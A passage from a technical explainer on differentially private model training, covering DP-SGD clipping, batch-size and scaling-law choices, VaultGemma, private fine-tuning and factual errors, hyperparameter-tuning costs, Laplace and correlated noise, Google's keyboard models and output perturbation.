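In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

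In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023) proved that, for strongly convex, Lipschitz losses, the difference in fairness between the private model and the best non-private one is at most proportional to √p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. The limit is lower when the model classifies a group's examples by a wide margin, because a small change in the parameters then alters few decisions.

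They calculated the limit for logistic regression with noise added to the finished model, at ε = 1. With 99% probability, privacy changes the gap between the accuracy for each sex and overall accuracy by at most 9.8 percentage points on 182,339 records from celebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and by at most 0.26 points on about 1.5 million census records. The limit covers only the change from the non-private model, which may itself be unfair. Their version of DP-SGD has no clipping step, so the theorem covers the harm from noise but not from the clipping in the example above.

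More recent evidence on uneven data is indirect. Partohaghighi and colleagues made the classes in MNIST increasingly unequal in size. From the mildest to the most severe imbalance, accuracy fell by 1.6 points without privacy, 4.0 with DP-SGD and 4.2 with WW-DP-SGD. Imbalance therefore hurt private training more, and adapting C did not prevent this. These overall accuracies do not show which classes lost most.

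### Signs of a badly chosen threshold

If clipping shortens almost no gradients, C is probably too high, and lowering it would reduce the noise with little distortion. If clipping shortens every gradient, C is not necessarily too low, because training can still work well, as with GPT-2. A useful test under plain gradient descent is to double C and halve the learning rate. If accuracy stays the same, C was mainly setting the step size. If accuracy rises, the original threshold was distorting the average. If accuracy falls, the extra noise outweighs any reduction in distortion.

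Training with clipping but without noise helps separate the two problems. If accuracy is still poor, the likely cause is clipping or the step size. Bu and colleagues cite ImageNet results in which a badly chosen threshold sharply reduced accuracy even at σ = 0. If the loss stops falling while the average unclipped gradient is clearly nonzero, that suggests clipped gradients are cancelling each other. If lowering C reduces accuracy mainly in small classes, the cause is probably the uneven effect described above.

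A developer should run these tests on public or similar data, because gradient lengths, losses and group accuracies computed from private records reveal information about those records. During the private run, the noisy count used for quantile tracking gives the fraction of clipped gradients and uses little of the privacy budget.

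## Choosing batch size, training length and model size

The noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. A larger batch size B lowers this directly but also raises the sampling rate q, so the same ε requires a larger σ. The table shows the net effect for a million records, with C = 1, T = 10,000 steps, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The values of σ come from the moments accountant. A tighter accountant would lower them but leave much the same pattern.

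| Batch size B | σ | Noise in the average, σC/B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.00087 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.00030 |
| 100,000 | 29.3 | 0.00029 |

Raising B from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies σ by 3.5, so the noise in the average falls by a factor of 2.9. Raising B tenfold again, to 100,000, multiplies σ by almost ten, so the noise falls by only about 3%.

When σ is small, ε depends mainly on rare outputs that plainly reveal a record, and slightly more noise makes these much rarer. Once σ is well above 1, it has to grow in proportion to q√T for a given ε. Since q = B/n, σ/B is then proportional to √T/(nε) whatever the batch size, and only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε can reduce it. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that the gains from larger batches fade at a batch size of around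 n√(ε/T), which is about 14,000 in this example.

Private training works best with much larger batches than ordinary training. Without privacy, training on batches of B examples for T steps works about as well as training on single examples for B × T steps, up to some critical batch size. DP-SGD adds noise at every step, however few examples the batch contains, which makes many steps on small batches much noisier than a few steps on large ones. Larger batches need more computation, since ten times the batch size for the same number of steps means ten times the work.

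### Image classifiers since 2016

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10, both at ε = 8. They trained the CIFAR-10 model's convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a public dataset of similar images.

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that a standard 40-layer network could be more accurate without extra data. They added five changes in turn, retuning the learning rate and noise as they went. The table gives accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8.

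| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation, which rescales each image separately | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardised weights in the convolutional layers | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.7% |

The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. The code averages the gradients of all the copies of an image before clipping, so one image still contributes at most C and the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Parameter averaging doesn't weaken it either, because it uses only parameters that are already private.

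With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies, accuracy on the official test reached 81.4%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method. It fell to 73.5% at ε = 4 and about 56% at ε = 1, where a simpler model with hand-designed image filters reached 60.3%. These values of ε don't include the privacy loss from tuning.

De and colleagues also found that the best settings depend on one another. For a smaller network with batches of 4,096, the best noise multiplier was about 3, which allowed roughly 2,500 steps. Training for longer reduced accuracy because every step needed more noise. As the batch grew, the best number of steps fell at first and then levelled off, so very large batches required many more passes over the data. The best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size before it also levelled off. They suggested batches of about 2,048 on this task for developers with limited computing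 power.

Their ImageNet experiments show the effect of a much larger increase in batch size. They retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on 300 million other images. At ε = 8, σ was 0.6 for batches of 1,024 and 9.1 for batches of 262,144. With the larger batches, the noise in the average was 17 times lower, and training took 4,000 steps instead of about 169,000. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 81.3%, but the number of passes over the data rose from about 136 to 800.

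*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) suggests that these lessons don't automatically carry over to sensitive data. It tested the same changes at ε = 3 on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS, which has 35,126 retinal photographs for training. Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. Training was kept at 20 passes, so the larger batches left only about 170 steps on EyePACS, probably too few. With more passes, one of the EyePACS models did benefit from the larger batch size. Altered copies of the images generally helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.

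Mokhtari and colleagues credit the best CIFAR-10 result without public data to *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023), whose method first trains the network on images generated by random processes. In their own tests, this method performed better than hand-designed filters on EyePACS but worse on CheXpert when both used a simple linear classifier.

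### Scaling laws for private language models

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the length of its training, so developers can plan a large run from smaller ones. To produce such laws for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They also varied the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 128,000) and the ratio r = σ/B, which they set to zero and 18 other values.

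They kept the actual batch size at 1,024 and assumed that noise affects the loss only through r. The loss measured at a given r then serves as an estimate for any larger batch with the same r. To plan a run, their program lists combinations of model size M, batch size B and steps T that use the available computation, approximated as

6 × M × B × T × (tokens per example).

For each combination, an accountant finds the r that meets the privacy budget, and the program looks up the predicted loss.

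The main analysis interpolates between measured losses instead of using a formula. McKenna and colleagues also fitted one, for N training examples:

loss = E + a/M^0.47 + b/N^0.12 + c · h^0.95 · M^0.07,

where h = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln r + 8)/1.6)).

Here E, a, b and c are constants, and h rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise increases. The factor M^0.07 means noise hurts larger models slightly more. The researchers preferred interpolation because they chose the form of h to fit the data, without a theoretical reason.

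The table gives the recommended settings at the point where more computation would add little benefit. Each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens.

| People in the data | ε | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 17 million | 78,000 | 9,600 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 16 | 70 million | 740,000 | 12,000 | 2.15 |
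| 100 million | 1 | 130 million | 220,000 | 58,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 1.66 |

Training on data from ten times as many people at ε = 1 gives nearly the same loss as raising ε to 16 on the smaller dataset. This is a strong reason to collect more data before weakening the privacy guarantee.

Private training works best with much smaller models than non-private training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, while scaling laws for private training typically give 1,000 to 100,000 when ε is between 1 and 10. Many combinations of batch size, training length and model size come within 1% of the lowest loss, and among these a smaller model is usually preferable because it takes less compute to run.

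The assumption about batch size is the weakest part of the method. When McKenna and colleagues varied the actual batch size while holding r fixed, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at high noise levels, and they could not explain why. But the curves for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were very similar, which supports using the laws for large batches.

Models with the same ε can also leak different amounts. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, McKenna and colleagues found batch sizes with almost the same predicted loss but substantially different limits on an attacker's advantage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, which developers use to improve accuracy, worsen measured privacy at a fixed ε. A developer can therefore compare attack limits when choosing between settings with similar accuracy.

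### VaultGemma

Google's team used a refined version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. When released in 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Training ran for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The noise in the average gradient was therefore about 0.0000012 times C. The team kept sequences short to make room for large batches. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step. The run covered about 53 trillion tokens, which is four times the size of the dataset and 53,000 tokens per parameter.

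At a noise multiplier of 0.614, larger batches still help. According to the rule n√(ε/T), the benefit for this dataset and number of steps fades at around 57 million sequences, over 100 times the team's batch size. Computing power therefore limited the team's noise reduction more than the amount of data did.

The table compares the scores, in percent, with those of Gemma 3 1B (a non-private model of similar size) and the largest version of GPT-2 (from 2019).

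| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The private model trails Gemma 3 most on factual recall. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

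In the memorisation test mentioned earlier, the model received 50 tokens from each sample. None of its continuations matched the next 50 tokens exactly or to within a 10% edit distance.

### Factual errors in private language models

A model that learns little from any one record may also fail to learn facts that few records contain. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models more often state something false instead of leaving those facts out.

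They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, with each 512-token sequence as the protected unit. The articles included 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. An automated method called FactScore split the text into claims and checked them against the original. The table shows the average percentage of claims it rated correct.

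| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning therefore lost most or all of the improvement. The differences from non-private fine-tuning were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Facts that GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning were largely unaffected.

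FactScore relies on a language model's judgements, which may be wrong, so five graduate students also rated claims from 30 AI topics. Their ratings sometimes differed from FactScore's, but they too found more errors in the private model's output. Among the higher-scoring articles, they found that the original supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16.

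Ramesh and colleagues tested VaultGemma in the same way. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which came out before those articles existed. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored about 50% on both sets, but is twice as large.

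One likely cause is that noise flattens the model's predictions. The privately fine-tuned models spread probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong tokens more likely.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, to be learned, and at ε ≤ 13 the model learned none. These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs such as VaultGemma, which answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. The invented facts made up only 580 examples per pass, and the noise needed for a given ε has a much larger effect when the dataset is small.

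### Pretraining on public data

The most effective way to improve a private model is to pretrain it on public data without noise, then use DP-SGD only on the sensitive data. The pretrained model has learned general features such as edges or grammar, so it needs fewer noisy steps, and sometimes only its last layer needs private training. De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7% by pretraining on ImageNet. When ImageNet was the private dataset, pretraining on four billion images from a Google collection raised accuracy at ε = 8 from 32.4% to 86.7%, close to the 88.5% that the same pretrained model reached without privacy.

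Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when it is pretrained on web data and only fine-tuned with differential privacy, because web data can be sensitive too. They describe a real person, "Peter W.", whose phone number GPT-2 had memorised from a technical document online. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model could still complete a sentence with his number, and the company could only answer that it had not chosen to protect his data. People also publish information by accident, or others publish it without their knowledge.

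Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on personal information can do harm beyond that of putting it online, because a model can spread it far beyond its original context, much as someone does harm by compiling a person's scattered details in one place. They also argue that explaining which data the guarantee covers is not enough, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and dividing data into protected and unprotected kinds makes it harder. They suggest pretraining on carefully selected data or data whose owners have consented. VaultGemma instead applies the guarantee to the web data itself, which greatly reduces accuracy.

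Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests measure private learning. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes. CLIP, a model trained on web data, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using the CIFAR-10 training set, which amounts to ε = 0.

The medical results of Mokhtari and colleagues provide a better test, and they show that the benefit of public data has to be measured for each task. On EyePACS, a dataset of retinal images, a model pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs reached an AUC of 80.8% at ε = 8, compared with 67.4% for the best model without public data. On CheXpert, when each method trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, hand-designed features did best at ε = 1, and pretrained features overtook them only at higher values of ε.

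### The privacy cost of tuning

Developers usually train many times with different settings and keep the best model. The choice depends on the private data, so publishing only the winning settings can still reveal information about that data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) gives an example with 40 data points in which adding eight outliers changed the best setting of a simple classifier. Anyone who saw that setting could infer that the outliers were present. Tuning without noise and then training once with DP-SGD therefore isn't fully private.

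If each of m runs has pure differential privacy with parameter ε, basic composition gives mε for the whole search. No better general bound exists for a fixed number of runs. For example, suppose a run fails with probability 10% on one dataset and about 27% on its neighbour, the largest increase that ε = 1 allows. A search that keeps the best of ten runs returns a failed model only if all ten fail. The probabilities of that are 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

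Papernot and Steinke avoid this by making the number of runs random. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Draw the number of runs K from a chosen probability distribution, and keep it secret.
2. For each run, pick a setting at random from a fixed list and train privately.
3. Release only the best model and its settings.

A search can now return a failed model because it stopped early, which makes the datasets harder to tell apart. If K follows a logarithmic distribution with an average of ten, the probabilities in the example become 2.8% and 8.5%, a factor of only 3. Papernot and Steinke proved that with this distribution the whole search has a parameter of at most 2ε, however large the average number of runs. Liu and Talwar had earlier proved a bound of 3ε using a geometric distribution.

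With the logarithmic distribution, however, the search may stop too soon. When the average is ten runs, it stops after just one run 27% of the time. A Poisson distribution stays closer to its average, but its privacy loss grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. The Poisson distribution gave the best trade-off when Papernot and Steinke tuned a learning rate on MNIST.

DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy, so they also proved versions of these results for Rényi differential privacy. They warn that tuning may double or triple ε in practice, and suggest reporting ε both with and without tuning if the full value is prohibitively large. Their theorems cover random search but not methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting. Scoring the models on the training data uses more of that data's privacy budget, but scoring them on separate records does not.

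*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) found that the general bound is not tight when the runs use DP-SGD, and *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) derived a tighter analysis. For a modest number of runs, adding up their Rényi privacy losses can also give a lower total than Liu and Talwar's method. The exponential mechanism is another option, but it needs a score that no single record can change much.

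Ponomareva and colleagues describe private hyperparameter tuning as still at an early stage. The least demanding approach is to tune as little as possible on private data. A developer can take the batch size, number of steps and model size from a scaling law, and tune the learning rate on similar public data.

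## Laplace noise and correlated noise on gradients

DP-SGD adds independent Gaussian noise to the gradients at every step. Some researchers have tried Laplace noise instead. Others have correlated the noise across steps, so that each step's noise cancels part of the noise from earlier steps. Laplace noise remains mostly experimental for large models, while Google uses correlated noise to train the language models in its phone keyboard.

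### Why Laplace noise is costly for large models

The scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, not on its Euclidean length. For a gradient of length C with p entries, that sum can reach C√p, and √p is about 11,200 for a model with 125 million parameters. A developer can keep the usual clipping and add 11,200 times as much noise, or clip the sum of absolute values to C. Clipping the sum shrinks a gradient that is spread evenly over all its entries to 1/11,200 of the length that ordinary clipping allows.

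Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LAP2*, a paper from February, propose a way to keep ordinary clipping with much less Laplace noise. They give up pure differential privacy and compute an (ε, δ) guarantee with a moments accountant, adding up a log moment for each entry of the gradient. The accountant can't use the real entries, because they are private, so it needs a list of values that is at least as revealing as any clipped gradient. If a gradient has length at most C, its k largest entries add up to at most C√k. LAP2 therefore uses the list

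C·(√i − √(i−1)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

which begins C, 0.41C, 0.32C, and whose first k values add up to exactly C√k.

The table gives accuracy in percent. SST-2 tests whether a model can identify the sentiment of a film review, and QNLI tests whether it can tell if a sentence answers a question. Both have two classes, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| Task | ε | Gaussian | Laplace, clipping the sum | LAP2 |
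|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.88 | 96.08 | 16.44 | 93.29 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.13 | 87.44 | 10.40 | 78.96 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned transformer | 0.5 | 96.90 | 47.04 | 98.18 |
| SST-2, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 1.16 | 89.65 | 50.21 | 83.32 |
| SST-2, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.54 | 87.16 | 48.97 | 87.88 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.93 | 82.17 | 50.18 | 82.87 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.52 | 80.41 | 49.97 | 60.87 |

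LAP2 performs far better than the older Laplace method but does not consistently beat Gaussian noise. It trailed Gaussian noise at every ε on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On SST-2 it did worse at ε = 1.16 than at the stricter 0.54, which suggests that tuning or chance affected the results. Its largest lead was in generating short descriptions from tables with a small GPT-2 model. At ε = 0.4, it scored 26.90 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, compared with 16.16 for Gaussian noise.

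Lower noise is unlikely to explain these leads. When a gradient is spread evenly over millions of entries, Laplace noise of scale b protects it about as well as Gaussian noise with standard deviation b. But Laplace noise of that scale has a standard deviation of 1.41b, so with tight accounting its standard deviation must be at least 41% larger than that of Gaussian noise for the same ε. Mohammady and colleagues acknowledge that adding up moments over millions of entries inflates the bound, and they recommend LAP2 for small and medium-sized models, although its leads came on the larger ones.

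LAP2's accounting also wrongly applies the benefit of random sampling to each entry separately, as if every entry had its own randomly drawn batch. In DP-SGD, a single draw decides whether a record affects all the entries or none, so an attacker can combine weak evidence from all of them. With q = 0.01, b = C/4 and 125 million parameters, LAP2's formula limits the log moment K(1) of one step to about 0.011, but an evenly spread gradient gives 6.8. The stated ε values therefore lack a valid proof, although the true values might not be higher than stated, because the list of entries is itself pessimistic.

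### Training with one private number per step

Laplace noise does not have this disadvantage when the private quantity is a single number, as it is in each step of zeroth-order training. The code draws a random direction v independently of the data, then measures the loss at θ + βv and θ − βv, where β is a small constant. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2β, estimates how steeply the loss rises along v. The code can clip this estimate for each example to between −C and C, add noise to the sum, and use the result to update the parameters along v.

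Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024) used this approach in DP-ZO, described in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*. Only the size of the step depends on private data, so only that number needs noise. They report that DP-ZO with Gaussian noise has a trade-off between privacy and accuracy comparable to that of DP-SGD. With Laplace noise, it satisfies pure differential privacy and is more accurate than DP-SGD under that stricter guarantee.

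Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.01 and a total pure ε of 4. Basic composition allows an ε of 0.004 per step, which sampling raises to 0.337 for the records in the batch. The Laplace scale is then C/0.337, or about 3C, regardless of the number of model parameters.

The method also saves memory because it needs no per-example gradients. But each step moves along only one random direction, which in a model with p parameters captures on average 1/p of the gradient's squared length. Training is therefore slow unless the model starts close to a good solution, as it often does in fine-tuning.

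The noise has to be added to the number itself. *Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Finetuning* (2024) reports that simply adding noise stopped the model from converging and left its output almost indistinguishable from random noise.

### Subtracting part of the previous noise

In plain gradient descent, the parameters after t steps depend on the sum of the noisy gradients from those steps. Independent noise accumulates in that sum, so its variance after three steps is three times that of one step. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* how to reduce this accumulation by making the noise at different steps partly cancel.

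Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be independent Gaussian draws. At each step, the code adds a new draw and subtracts half of the previous one. The table compares the variance this noise adds to the running sum with the variance independent noise would add at the same privacy level, when each record is used once.

| Step | Noise added | Noise in the running sum | Variance | Variance with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
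| 1 | z₁ | z₁ | 1.31 | 1 |
| 2 | z₂ − ½z₁ | ½z₁ + z₂ | 1.64 | 2 |
| 3 | z₃ − ½z₂ | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃ | 1.97 | 3 |

The first variance is 1.31 instead of 1 because an attacker can undo the cancellation. Adding half of the first noisy gradient to the second removes z₁ and leaves g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂, which exposes the record behind g₁ a second time, at half strength. The same method exposes it at step 3 at quarter strength. The record's total squared influence is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 = 1.3125, so every noise draw needs 1.3125 times the variance. Subtracting more of the old noise improves the cancellation but increases the extra variance required.

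Correlated noise makes individual gradients less accurate. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, it raised the average error in each gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut the average error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

### The matrix formulation and DP-FTRL

Stack the T clipped gradients as the rows of a matrix G. The running sums are then AG, where A has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above it. A correlated-noise method splits A into a product UV and releases

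U(VG + Z) = A(G + V⁻¹Z),

where Z holds independent Gaussian draws. The left side shows why the result is private: it adds ordinary Gaussian noise to VG and then processes the noisy result. The right side shows how to run it: at each step, the code adds one row of V⁻¹Z to the gradient and trains as usual. These are the matrices for the three-step example.

| Row | A | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
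| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, 1, 0 | ½, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | ½, ½, 1 | ¼, ½, 1 |

If each record is used once, the longest column of V determines the noise needed for privacy, and the longest row of U determines how much of that noise reaches the running sums. The largest error is proportional to the product of the two lengths, which here is √1.3125 × √1.5 ≈ 1.40. DP-SGD is the special case in which V is the identity matrix, and its product is √3 ≈ 1.73.

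The advantage of correlated noise grows with the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, independent noise gives an error of 100, in units of σC. Subtracting 99% of the previous draw at each step reduces the largest error to about 10. Pillutla and colleagues show that the smallest achievable error over T steps is between ln(2T + 1)/π and 1 + ln(T)/π, which is between 3.2 and 3.9 for 10,000 steps.

Each gradient depends on the noisy model that earlier steps produced, so changing one record also changes later gradients. Denisov and colleagues proved in 2022 that the analysis can ignore this indirect effect when the noise is Gaussian. Pillutla and colleagues warn that this is not true for every kind of noise, so a developer can't simply substitute Laplace noise.

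Much of the literature calls correlated-noise training DP-FTRL, after "follow the regularised leader". That algorithm chooses the parameters θ that minimise

s·θ + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2η),

where s is the sum of past gradients. Without limits on the parameters, the answer is θ₀ − ηs, which is exactly where gradient descent arrives. Pillutla and colleagues therefore prefer the name "DP-SGD with correlated noise". Early versions used a fixed binary tree to decide which noise to reuse, while later ones search for good matrices numerically.

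### Memory, repeated passes and sampling

A general matrix V may combine noise from every earlier step. The code can regenerate old draws from a random seed instead of storing them, but at step 10,000 it must still combine 10,000 vectors, each as large as the model. Banded matrix factorisation reduces this work by allowing non-zero entries in V only on the main diagonal and a few diagonals just below it. The buffered linear Toeplitz matrix (BLT) instead keeps a small number of running combinations of past noise.

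For a model with p parameters, Pillutla and colleagues give these costs, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Work per step | Memory | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | p | p | √T |
| General matrix | Tp | p + T² | ln(T)/π plus a constant |
| w bands | wp | wp | depends on w |
| BLT with d buffers | dp | dp | ln(T)/π plus a constant, if d is large enough |

Each stored vector takes as much memory as one per-example gradient, so a method that keeps 16 vectors needs 64 GB for a billion-parameter model. Splitting the model across devices also splits this memory.

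Limiting V to w bands helps when training uses a record more than once, because each gradient then affects only w consecutive rows of VG. If a record's appearances are at least w steps apart, they affect separate rows, so k appearances multiply its squared influence by only k. Appearances closer together can reinforce each other and require more noise.

Correlated noise is most useful where DP-SGD cannot rely on random sampling, or where sampling helps too little. For one pass of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶, the table shows the largest standard deviation of the noise in any running sum, in units of C. The left-hand figures use the ε limits for Poisson sampling that Chua and colleagues calculated, and the right-hand figures use the best possible matrices.

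| ε | DP-SGD with Poisson sampling | Correlated noise without sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 50 | 7 to 9 |
| 0.031 | 130 | 340 to 425 |

Correlated noise does much better than independent noise at ε = 1.96, but independent noise does better at the very strict ε = 0.031 because random sampling hides each record so well. The ε at which the better method changes depends on the number of steps and passes, so a developer needs to recalculate it for each run. Random sampling also improves privacy for correlated noise generated with a suitably banded matrix, so the two techniques can be combined.

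Less noise in the running sums does not guarantee a better model, so *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) analyses the final learning error directly. It derives precise bounds for linear regression and proves that correlated noise can improve on DP-SGD. The gain depends on how many directions in the data matter and how much the curvature of the loss varies across them.

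### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, the Android keyboard, uses language models for features such as next-word prediction. Google trains them by federated learning, in which training happens across many phones while the raw data stays on each one (McMahan and Thakurta, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, 2022). These models first received formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

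Correlated noise suits training on phones because the server cannot sample them freely. A phone takes part only when it is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and idle enough to finish the job. Google's earlier system instead limited how often a phone could contribute, for instance to once every 144 hours, and calculated the privacy loss from the observed time between contributions.

Google Research announced a replacement in October 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones now upload encrypted training data once, and the server does all the training inside secure hardware that runs only published programs. Because all the uploads are available in advance, the program can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible.

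They compared the two systems on an English model, with 6,500 phones per round. Both used correlated Gaussian noise with BLT matrices. The table shows both systems after 5,000 rounds at the same privacy loss, 0.232 in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A single Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ has a zCDP privacy loss of 1/(2σ²).

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
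| Most times one phone contributed | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system therefore needed 46% less noise. This reduction came from the schedule, so it does not show that correlated noise is better than independent noise. The schedule uses 6,500 phones per round, so 11.8 million uploads provide about 1,815 rounds before any phone has to appear again. After about 5,450 rounds, some phones would have to appear a fourth time, and the noise would have to jump. Daly and colleagues advise stopping just before such a jump.

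They also ran a live test comparing the existing production model with models from the new system, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best new model had a privacy loss of 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the production model after adjusting for the same correlated-noise mechanism. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change meaningfully.

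A threefold reduction in the zCDP parameter reduces ε by a smaller factor. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.2 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one.

The new system also reached more people. For a Japanese model, the earlier system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, and favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

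So far the system has trained models of at most 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model. It also gets no privacy benefit from sampling, because Google can see which encrypted uploads enter each round. Hiding that selection from Google, for example by shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify, would lower the privacy loss with the same amount of noise.

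## Output perturbation: adding noise to the trained model

Output perturbation trains a model in the ordinary way, then adds noise once to the finished parameters. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) gave the standard version for linear classifiers, a four-step procedure.

1. Scale every input vector to length at most 1, and fix the penalty strength Λ without looking at the data.
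2. Find the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss plus (Λ/2)·‖θ‖².
3. Compute the sensitivity Δ = 2/(nΛ), the farthest that replacing one of the n records can move θ*.
4. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ), and release θ* + b.

This noise is a variant of Laplace noise whose density depends on the noise vector's Euclidean length, and it gives pure differential privacy for the same reason Laplace noise does. For a model with p parameters, the vector's direction is chosen uniformly at random and its length is drawn from a gamma distribution with mean pΔ/ε. Gaussian noise also works and gives an (ε, δ) guarantee.

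Output perturbation needs no per-example gradients and no changes to the training code, but its guarantee covers only the noisy parameters. The training logs, the checkpoints and θ* itself must stay secret. DP-SGD, by contrast, also protects every intermediate version of the model.

### How far one record can move the minimum

Write J(θ; D) for the penalised loss on dataset D. Suppose D contains a record d where its neighbour D′ contains d′, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two minimisers. At θ₂, the gradient of J(θ; D′) is zero. The two losses differ in a single term, so

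∇J(θ₂; D) = (1/n)·[∇ℓ(θ₂; d) − ∇ℓ(θ₂; d′)].

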